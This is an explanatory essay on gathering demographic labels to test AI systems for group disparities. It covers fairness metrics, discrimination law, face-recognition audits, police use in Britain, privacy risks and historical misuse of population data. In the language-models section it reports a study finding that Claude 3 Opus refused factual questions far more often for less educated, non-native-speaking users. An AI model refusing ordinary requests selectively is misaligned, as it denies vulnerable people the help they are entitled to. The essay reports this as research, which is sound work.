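# Demographic Data in AI Systems: The Arguments For and Against Collecting and Using Group Labels

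## What it means to break data down by group

Disaggregating data means reporting results separately for each group of people instead of as one average. The groups may be races, sexes, age bands, disabled and non-disabled people, or speakers of different languages. Governments have published unemployment and death rates this way for generations. In artificial intelligence, the practice is called disaggregated evaluation, and it involves measuring how well a system, such as one that scores loan applicants or transcribes speech, performs for each group. This requires a group label for each person, a recorded or estimated statement that the person belongs to a group. Such labels are sensitive, people disagree about what the groups are, and some people believe that an institution that wants to be fair should not look at the labels at all.

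A small example shows why it helps to break data down by group. A system that serves 900 people in group A and 100 in group B might get the right result for 97% of A and 70% of B. That makes 873 correct results in A and 70 in B, for an overall success rate of 94.3%. This average is accurate and sounds fine, but B has 30 of the 57 failures despite having only a tenth of the people, and its members are ten times as likely as members of A to get a wrong result. If the success rate in B fell to 60%, the overall rate would fall by only one point, to 93.3%. Measuring the average more carefully would not reveal the gap between the groups, because that requires a record of which group each person belongs to.

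The 27-point gap between A and B is a disparity, a measured difference between groups. It may or may not be unfair. The developers may have trained the system on few people like those in B, B's cases may be harder, or part of the gap may be due to chance, since B has only 100 people.

### Three things people do with a group label

People who argue about "using race in AI" are often arguing about different uses of group labels. An analyst can use the labels to measure a system's results, a developer can use them while training the system, and an organisation can use them as an input to decisions about individuals.

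When a group label is used only for measurement, the analyst has it but the system never receives it, and nobody's result changes because of it. Acting on the findings need not involve the model either. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports a healthcare manager's account of a model that predicted worse sepsis outcomes for patients who spoke English as a second language. Part of the problem was that the organisation had no material about the infection in Spanish.

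In training, developers use the labels to shape the model, for instance by giving more weight to the records of a poorly served group or by penalising the model for gaps between groups. The finished model can still be group-blind, meaning that it does not receive the label when it decides. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that a model trained this way still treats groups differently if its other inputs correlate with the group. Where those inputs reveal the group only in part, they argued, the model also treats members of the same group differently from one another.

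A group-aware model receives a person's group label when it makes a decision. The label may be an input like income or blood pressure, or it may determine which cut-off score applies. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested a method that learns a separate cut-off score for each group to bring their error rates closer together.

One can accept measurement by group and reject group-aware decisions without contradiction, as American mortgage rules do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires a lender to ask anyone seeking a mortgage on their main home for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If the applicant declines to answer, the lender must note ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from sight or surname. Yet the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation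 of applications* bars the same lender, with narrow exceptions, from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". The lender may use age in a statistically sound credit score, provided that the score does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over.

Training is the unclear case. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American lending. It found that many firms keep labels away from the people who build the models and have a separate compliance team hold them and run the tests. At some firms the builders may not see the results, so they learn that a model has to change but not how. One lender gave its builders a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing anyone's race, but limited the number of runs because a builder who ran it 150 times could begin to infer the hidden information.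 Another firm generates many candidate models and uses the labels only to score them, and its lawyers were content with that. The industry has not settled whether choosing a model by its group results counts as measurement or training.

### Four measures from one table

"How well it performs for each group" can mean several things, and these can conflict. In an invented example, a hospital tests a new model on the records of 1,000 former patients whose later history the hospital already knows. The model gives each patient either a 20% or a 60% risk of returning to hospital within a month, and flags those with the higher score for a nurse's visit.

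| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged, and readmitted | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged, not readmitted | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but readmitted | 80 | 60 |
| Not flagged, not readmitted | 320 | 240 |
| **Selection rate** | 20% | 40% |
| **False positive rate** | 11% | 25% |
| **False negative rate** | 57% | 33% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags (100 of 500 younger patients and 200 of 500 older ones). The false positive rate is the share flagged among patients who did not come back (40 of 360 younger patients and 80 of 320 older ones). The false negative rate is the share not flagged among patients who did come back (80 of 140 younger patients and 60 of 180 older ones). A model is calibrated if patients return at the rate their scores predict. This model is perfectly calibrated for both age groups, since in each group 60% of the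 patients with a 60% score returned, as did 20% of those with a 20% score.

Whether the model is fair depends on the measure. Its scores are calibrated for both age groups. Older patients are selected for nursing visits at twice the rate of younger ones, though they also return to hospital more often (36% against 28%). Younger patients have reason to object to the false negative rate, because the model misses more than half of those who turn out to need help. The hospital could close that last gap without changing the scores, by flagging some under-65s who score 20% while passing over older patients with the same score, but it would then be using age in individual decisions. With a two-level score like this one, the false positive and false negative rates mathematically cannot both match across groups if the outcome is more common in one group and the scores are calibrated in both but imperfect.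 A more accurate model would reduce the errors and narrow these gaps.

Researchers usually reduce such tables to a single gap. Tomar uses common definitions. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference in selection rate between groups, 20 points here. The equalised odds gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one in false positive rates and the other in true positive rates (the share of returning patients whom the model caught), and here it is 24 points. Employment auditors prefer a ratio. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) describes New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The hospital's younger patients would score 0.5. American employers have long used a rule of thumb that any ratio under 0.8, or four-fifths, deserves a closer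 look.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

These measures are based on two ideas from American discrimination law, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) compares. Disparate treatment is intentional harm to someone because of their race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court first applied the disparate-impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case.

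Showing disparate impact requires knowing or estimating who belongs to which group. But lenders told Black and colleagues that they withhold group labels from model builders for fear of disparate treatment claims.

By 2025 the federal government had turned against disparate impact claims. Mondaq reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, was under orders to close every complaint based on disparate impact by 23 September that year. In a rule amended in 2026, the CFPB interprets the credit discrimination statute as not covering these claims, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. Employees can still bring disparate impact claims themselves in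 federal court, according to the National Law Review, and many states have their own laws.

### Where labels come from, and why firms lack them

The most direct way to get a person's group label is to ask them. Experts strongly favour this method, known as self-identification, according to Bogen, who worked on the problem at Meta before joining the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. LinkedIn offers its American users a voluntary survey covering race, gender, disability, sexual orientation and more. Response rates to such surveys tend to be low, and some communities decline more often than others, which can skew the results.

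Group labels can also come from an observer's judgement. American employers who must report the make-up of their workforce use this method when an employee does not answer. Observers are often wrong. Bogen cites healthcare research in which observed labels differed from patients' own answers in up to 66% of cases. But a landlord who turns away a guest for being Black acts on the race he perceives, so an observer's guess may be more relevant than the guest's own answer when studying discrimination of this kind. Airbnb worked with an outside partner to record users' perceived race to find out whether hosts accepted some guests less often than others.

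Firms can also infer labels, or they can buy or borrow a dataset that already contains them and join it to their own records. Race is most often inferred from names and addresses. Some tests need no labels on real people. For example, a tester can send CV-screening software applications from fictional people whose names are common in different communities.

Despite these many routes to demographic data, most companies did not have it when Andrus and colleagues asked. Their study, published in March 2021, drew on interviews with 38 people at 26 organisations, nearly all for-profit technology companies and most of them American. Almost every participant described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Virtually all the companies that gathered their own data had gender and age. But few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service had direct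 access to race, so most did not try to check their products for racial bias. One product manager at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

The reasons were more institutional than technical. European law includes race among the special categories of data that it protects most strictly. Few participants thought this ruled collection out, but their companies preferred not to take the risk. Lawyers worried that measuring a disparity without a plan to fix it would create evidence for a lawsuit against the firm. Practitioners worried about how it would look for a company that people already distrusted to ask for this data. In American finance, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex for credit other than mortgages. It makes an exception for lenders testing themselves,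 but one participant told Andrus and colleagues that hardly anyone answers the optional surveys, and that better data could increase the firm's liability.

These people worked on fairness or close to it, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts, so the study identifies obstacles but doesn't measure how common each one is. It is also more than five years old, but later evidence points the same way, at least in lending. Black and colleagues found in 2026 that financial firms still generally lack data on self-identified race outside mortgages. They suggest that the regulator's acceptance of estimates has given firms a reason not to ask. Data on disability are even scarcer. Tomar states more broadly that most institutions that audit their systems do so with incomplete labels, but he offers this as background, without a count.

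Developers of general-purpose models publish little about groups either. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources. The developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, and outside researchers did most of the bias evaluation.

### Four positions

Supporters of collecting the data use the example of groups A and B to argue that an institution will not fix a failure it cannot see, and that the people it fails bear the harm. They disagree about what should happen once the gap is visible.

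The privacy objection applies as soon as the record exists, before anyone uses it. A list of who is gay, disabled or Muslim is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a promise to use it only for measurement would not stop a thief or a future government from using it for something else. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France and many other European countries collect no racial statistics at all.

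Others distrust the categories. A manager in the hiring business complained to Andrus and colleagues that official forms offer "six boxes for your race" and two for gender. An average over a badly defined group can mislead as much as an average over everyone. A white paper from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, adds that collecting more data can itself harm marginalised people, and can draw attention to bias in systems that perhaps nobody should have deployed, such as scores used to help decide who stays in jail before trial.

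The last camp holds that fair treatment means group-blind treatment. The Justice Department, as quoted by Mondaq, said that employment law "guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes". Some in this camp object only to group-aware decisions and would still let an auditor count results by group. Stricter members also object to training a model towards equal results, and they deny that a disparity by itself is evidence of anything wrong.

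## The case for collecting group data: failures that averages hide

The case for collecting group labels begins with the fact that individual applicants cannot see how others were treated. A woman who is denied a loan does not know how the lender treated men with the same income and debts. If the lender neither records nor estimates its applicants' sex, it does not know either. Even if its model never receives anyone's sex, the lender could still be turning away women it should have accepted.

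The Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021) discusses this problem as one of the "risks of non-use". When software discriminates, it usually does so indirectly, by picking up patterns that correlate with race or sex, so checking the list of inputs will not reveal it. Almost all proposed methods for finding or correcting such discrimination need group labels. Without them, a firm has difficulty testing for it before release and may learn of a failure only through public complaints. The white paper describes a cycle of release, scandal and hurried redesign. Google's photo app tagged pictures of Black users as gorillas, and the Apple Card reportedly gave women lower credit limits than men. In both cases, users drew attention to the problem by posting their own experiences.

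Complaints can also be wrong, and a few angry posts about the Apple Card could not have shown whether it discriminated unlawfully. New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

Supporters of collection argue that without group labels or estimates, a claimant cannot show disparate impact. An engineer who does not know which group a system fails cannot tell which examples to add to the training data, or whether a fix has worked. They add that a firm has little to fear from a gap nobody can demonstrate. Company lawyers fear that measurement creates evidence against the firm. Supporters see this as a reason to make measurement compulsory, because while it is voluntary, firms that look for disparities take on a legal risk that other firms avoid.

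Supporters also argue that not collecting group data is not a neutral choice, because people can go without help as a result. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. According to the Partnership on AI, this largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. The disease was already hitting these communities harder while the records were incomplete.

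Civil rights organisations make a related argument about work. *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, is a collection from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology. In it, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns that hiring tools trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination, so employers should test a tool on their own data and monitor its effects once it is in use. These checks require some record or estimate of applicants' race, age or disability. But civil rights groups are also wary of data collection, and the same volume includes an essay on mass surveillance by the immigration authorities and large technology companies.

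The Partnership on AI is similarly cautious. It points out that small-scale studies and interviews can also reveal unequal treatment, and that institutions have often used information about Black communities to police them more closely. Its argument does not justify every company holding a label for every customer. The studies that made the case for collecting group data famous make it easier to judge how much data that case requires.

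### The founding studies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the portraits by sex and by skin type, using a dermatological scale.

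"Gender Shades," a 2018 paper, tested how accurately three companies' products classified the gender of people in portraits. Microsoft's product was right for 93.7% of the faces. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Face++, a Chinese service, misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, and IBM's product misclassified 34.7%, while both misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but roughly 70% of Microsoft's errors. If they had been one face in 25, the same error rate would have lowered Microsoft's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Splitting the results by sex alone would also have understated the problem, because Microsoft's error rate for all women was about 11%.

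The researchers labelled the politicians' skin type by eye, with a dermatologist's help, and took sex from names, pronouns and photographs, so none of the politicians had to fill in a form. With these labels, a few people using public photographs found a failure that three large companies had either missed or not disclosed, though people who distrust such categories object to labels of this kind.

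Recognising whose face is in a photograph is a different task from guessing the person's sex, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested it on a much larger scale. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covers 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people from police, visa, immigration and border files. The American police photographs came with a recorded race. For the international photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy.

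In one-to-one matching, which passport gates use, a false positive means the software accepts two different people as the same person. Many algorithms made this error 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap varied greatly by developer. Some algorithms from Asian companies showed no large difference between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter, although NIST did not test the cause. Some of the most accurate algorithms also had some of the smallest differences between groups, but a buyer who saw only average accuracy could not have identified them.

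Large ratios between groups' error rates persist in newer software. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison tools, cites figures from the Federation of American Scientists on the best-performing system of March 2025. For every false positive among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, the system produced 358 among West African women older than 65. The ratio is evidence of a gap between a badly served group and a well served one, but a large multiple of a tiny error rate can still be small, so the ratio doesn't show how many people the gap harms.

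The third founding study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined group-blind software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The developer had trained the software to predict what each patient would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. The researchers obtained the records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at one large hospital.

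Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the scores were calibrated for cost within each group. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, and the software treated that lower spending as a sign of better health. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health at the enrolment score would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 18% to 47%.

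Leaving race out of this system's inputs did not prevent the fault. Finding it required both group labels and a measure of illness that did not depend on cost. An auditor who knew everyone's race but compared only costs would have passed the system.

### Face searches by British police

The most detailed recent example comes from Britain, where police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. In December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the Cognitec software used for these searches.

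The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had stated their own sex and ethnicity. It compared these with roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The software was almost perfect when the volunteer was in the database, ranking the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

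The differences appeared in another 3,914 searches, where the volunteer was not in the database and any face the software returned was wrong. Police can set a threshold for how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. These are the shares of such searches that returned at least one wrong face:

| Person in the search photograph | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
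|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| **All** | **0.0%** | **2.7%** | **32.6%** |

At the 0.8 setting, the average rate of false matches was 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was nearly 10%. A table by ethnicity alone would also have hidden this, since the 5.5% rate for Black people combines a high rate for women with a very low one for men. The 0.9 setting removed the false matches, but the software then failed to return about 8% of the people who were in the database, and it missed more Black people (13%) than white people (9%) or Asian people (2%).

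The wrong faces usually belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph. The people at risk are those whose custody photographs are on file, because a false match can make one of them a suspect in a crime someone else committed.

How often each group is wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong matches at the 0.7 setting. White men account for 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of those matches, about three times as many as Black women, because police search for so many more white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search photographs can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

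Group data can also expose disparities in how people use a system, which a test of the software's accuracy would not detect. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) relays figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from the force and the Guardian reported. In 2025, South Wales officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 271 people they had chosen to check. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. The numbers are small and do not show why officers chose each person, but the force said they raised "concerns about disproportionality" and began a review.

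Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, argues that average accuracy is not enough to judge whether police face recognition is fair. The classifier he tested is right only 75% of the time, so his results are weak evidence about the software that police use. But they show how an audit by race alone can miss a larger disparity. The share of cases the classifier missed ranged from 14% to 31% across racial groups and from 11% to 50% across age groups.

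### Language models

Evidence by group is thinner for language models, partly because developers publish so little of it. On LMArena, a widely used public ranking, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 of these votes, cast on 53 models between April and July 2025, by the subject of the question. About 30% of the questions concerned programming and software, and the models' order changed from subject to subject. More than a thousand prompts were only greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. A hospital that chooses a model by its overall rank is therefore relying heavily on the preferences of programmers, with some noise from votes on greetings.

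Jung and colleagues sorted the votes by topic, which cannot show whether a model serves some people worse than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested for this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) by giving three models factual questions preceded by short made-up biographies. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person who was not a native English speaker, against 3.6% with no biography. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the figures may not hold today, but the method works on any model and requires no sensitive data about real users.

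### From finding a gap to closing it

These studies help the people in the worst-served group only if someone acts on the results. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked whether anyone had. In August 2018, they ran the *Gender Shades* portraits through new versions of the three products from that first audit, and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered.

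| | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up | Errors on all faces, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved most on the group they had served worst, and their overall error rates also fell. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, had error rates on darker-skinned women similar to those of the original three before the audit. These results are the best evidence that publishing a gap leads firms to close it, and they count against the idea that a developer must make a system worse for one group to improve it for another.

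The comparison still covers five companies, and nobody assigned them at random. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not tell whether those two had improved more slowly or started further behind. The retest also used the same portraits, and a company that knows what is in a test can improve on it without improving as much elsewhere. However, the gains at Microsoft and Face++ were large enough that some of the improvement was probably real. Amazon disputed the results, saying that guessing sex from a face differed from the face matching it sold to police. In 2020, it suspended police use of its face recognition during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd.

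After the health-care study, Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the software's developer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With that version, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same scores fell by 84%. The researchers used group labels to find the bias and confirm that the repair worked, but the software still did not use race in decisions about patients.

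British police chiefs knew their facial recognition system was biased and let the bias persist. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Home Office tests had found more false positives among women as early as 2022. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the National Physical Laboratory's work that the system more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

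The police faced a difficulty because pictures from security cameras are often poor, and a strict threshold may discard correct matches along with wrong ones. The published figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests stresses that a trained operator and an investigator must both review every result and look for other evidence before acting. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

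That defence depends on officers doing the checks, and the government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether they were. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectors' findings, published in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. Some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiry, and in a small number of cases this led to inappropriate action. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp reports the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, although the two figures may count matches differently.

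A software update may have offered a remedy in the meantime. The police were running a 2020 version of the Cognitec software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose to buy a different algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

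In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru publicly named the companies they audited, but the British findings stayed with the government and the police for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. It called this "disappointing". After the findings were published, the APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee the police, said it seemed clear that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

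Some forces have acted without that pressure. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The pause was already in place when the ICO's auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for an independent watchdog for police use of the technology on 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported.

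## The privacy case against collection, and the European exception

The National Physical Laboratory tested British police software on volunteers who had agreed to state their ethnicity. A company that wants to test a product on its own customers needs a label for each of them, but those customers have not volunteered to be tested on. The privacy objection applies mainly to records like these, which attach a sensitive fact to a named person and can stay in a company's or government's files for years.

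### How a group label can harm the person it describes

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe the risks of collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer. They do not argue against all collection, but they criticize fairness researchers for tending to treat missing data as a technical obstacle and paying little attention to what happens to the people who supply data.

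The most direct harm is that anyone who obtains a sensitive record can use it to discriminate against the person it describes, who will rarely be able to prove it. The worst cases involve governments, which can use such records to decide whom to detain or deport. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that public agencies increasingly ask companies for the data they hold. This data can put people at risk even if it doesn't include their immigration status, because someone's country of birth, language and contacts can together suggest that they lack immigration papers.

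Removing names from the data gives limited protection, especially to members of small groups. Suppose an employer publishes average performance scores for a team of 20 people: 3.9 for the whole team and 4.0 for the 19 members without a disability. The team's scores total 78 and the 19 members' scores total 76, so any reader can work out that the one disabled member scored 2.0. Publishers of statistics usually guard against this by withholding figures for very small groups, but these are often the groups a fairness test most needs to examine. Splitting the data further to find hidden failures also makes the people in each group easier to identify.

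Data can also do harm without leaking, through function creep, which is the use of data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 to score federal prisoners' risk of reoffending and help choose rehabilitation programmes for them. Its developers trained it on demographic data and criminal histories. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the Bureau of Prisons was instructed to use the scores to help decide which prisoners to move to home confinement. The new purpose may have been humane, but nobody had designed the tool or gathered the data for it.

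Asking for consent does not fully solve this problem. A company often cannot list every future use when it collects the data, and many users click "accept" only because they need the service. Refusing to answer also offers limited protection, because software trained on similar people's answers can estimate the missing one.

Collection can also add to the surveillance of the communities it is meant to help. Governments and companies have repeatedly subjected disadvantaged groups to intrusive data gathering in the name of better services, and some members of these groups now distrust any new request for data. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, shared its users' HIV status with analytics firms. After this became known, far fewer users disclosed their status on the app. When people withhold data for this reason, fairness tests become least reliable for those with the most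 to fear from exposure.

The data in the PATTERN and Grindr cases were not collected to test for bias. The cases show how sensitive data can spread, but not how often this happens to data collected for fairness tests.

### Population records turned against minorities

The most serious examples come from official statistics. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) list ten cases in which states used population data in major human rights abuses, or statistical officials tried to expand data systems when such abuse was highly likely. Six of the ten are from the Holocaust.

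In the 1930s, Dutch officials built a population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". They wanted to simplify local administration and assist social research. Germany invaded in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official who ran the register, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti. These registers, and the identity cards that went with them, helped the occupiers find people and deport them to the death camps. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France.

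The register cannot explain the whole difference, because the three countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and in how easily people could hide or escape. Better evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, had avoided registration. People who had already fled once may also have been quicker to hide, but hiding would have been harder for someone whose address was on file.

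The United States has its own history of such misuse. War Department agents counted the Choctaw in 1830, the Creek in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835, in connection with their forced expulsion from their lands east of the Mississippi. In an 1884 census of the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, the authorities assigned each man a numbered brass tag whose shape showed his tribe. They severely punished men who did not wear their tags at all times.

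During the Second World War, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. The law forbade the Census Bureau to release individuals' answers, but in 1942 the Bureau told the army how many Japanese Americans lived in areas as small as a city block, which helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast. Seltzer and Anderson call statistics this local "mesodata". They contain no names, but they are detailed enough to guide an operation like the removal, for which national or state totals are much less useful.

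The legal protection for names did not last either. Congress suspended it in a 1942 wartime law, and documents uncovered in 2007 show that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Those people had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality.

These histories are a strong argument against permanent registers that link group labels to names and addresses, and a reason for caution about detailed local statistics. They apply less to small test sets. A hostile government could not have used the politicians' portraits in *Gender Shades*, or the laboratory's volunteers, to round up a minority. Population data can also help victims of abuse. Seltzer and Anderson note that such data have provided important evidence in prosecutions for human rights crimes.

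### What American agencies cannot see

After the Watergate scandal, fear of government files led Congress to pass the Privacy Act of 1974. The act allows federal agencies to collect only the personal information they need for their work, a rule privacy lawyers call data minimisation. With some exceptions, agencies may not share that information or put it to new uses. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency that wants to add a question to a form must usually invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office.

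Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, treat these laws as a large experiment in data minimisation that had been running for nearly 50 years. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, argue that the laws have protected privacy but left many agencies unable to tell whether their programmes discriminate.

On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Gupta and colleagues read all 25 of the plans that agencies published in response. In 21 of them, the agency cited a lack of demographic data as an obstacle. Few agencies had a firm remedy. Eight planned to change their forms, four to link their records with another agency's, two to run surveys and one to estimate people's race. Thirteen gave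 at most a partial or general description of what they would do.

The researchers also examined ten agencies that handle very large numbers of claims, from tax refunds to food assistance. None systematically collected demographic data that it could compare with its programmes' results, and only two had an established way to get such data from other records. The Social Security Administration links its files to Census Bureau surveys, and the health department combines Social Security's data with estimates to check for racial bias in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

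The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race, ethnicity or sex, because the Treasury reads the law as allowing only the questions that the tax code mentions. The IRS said it would need a change in the law to link its records to census data for an equity assessment. The housing department did ask about race in its disaster grant programme, but only successful applicants had to answer, so nobody could tell whether the programme was rejecting some groups more often than others.

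The Department of Agriculture had the opposite problem, because its systems required data that people had not given. When applicants for food assistance left the question about race blank, officials filled it in based on how the applicants looked, and they continued to do this into the early 2020s. The department had banned such guesses in 2011, but its customer database still required an entry for race as late as 2019, and staff in county offices kept guessing the race of farmers who applied for aid. Gupta and colleagues call such results "pathological". A rule that discourages asking people about their race can leave them with labels they did not choose and may not know about.

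Privacy law is only part of the reason these data are missing. The ban on asking about race for many farm and small business loans comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an antidiscrimination law. Gupta and colleagues also found old computer systems, shortages of money and staff, and officials who feared that evidence of bias would lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. Agencies are often more cautious than the law requires. In a 2018 federal survey, 47 of 79 respondents said that statutes against data sharing prevented them from linking records, but 66 blamed other regulations and policies. Agencies can link records lawfully, as the Social Security Administration's arrangement shows.

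Organisations sometimes argue against scrutiny on privacy grounds. When the EEOC proposed to collect pay data by race and sex, employers raised privacy concerns, and the agency reviewed its rules for keeping figures on small groups confidential. The White House budget office approved the plan in 2016 but suspended it a year later, partly over privacy. A federal judge reinstated it in 2019 after finding that the office had acted arbitrarily. Mortgage lenders similarly argued that publishing individual loan records, which include race, would expose borrowers. Consumer groups replied that such records had been public for years and there was no evidence that anyone had used them to harm borrowers. In 2018 the CFPB decided to alter the published records to make borrowers harder to identify, and judged that the benefits of publication justified the remaining risk.

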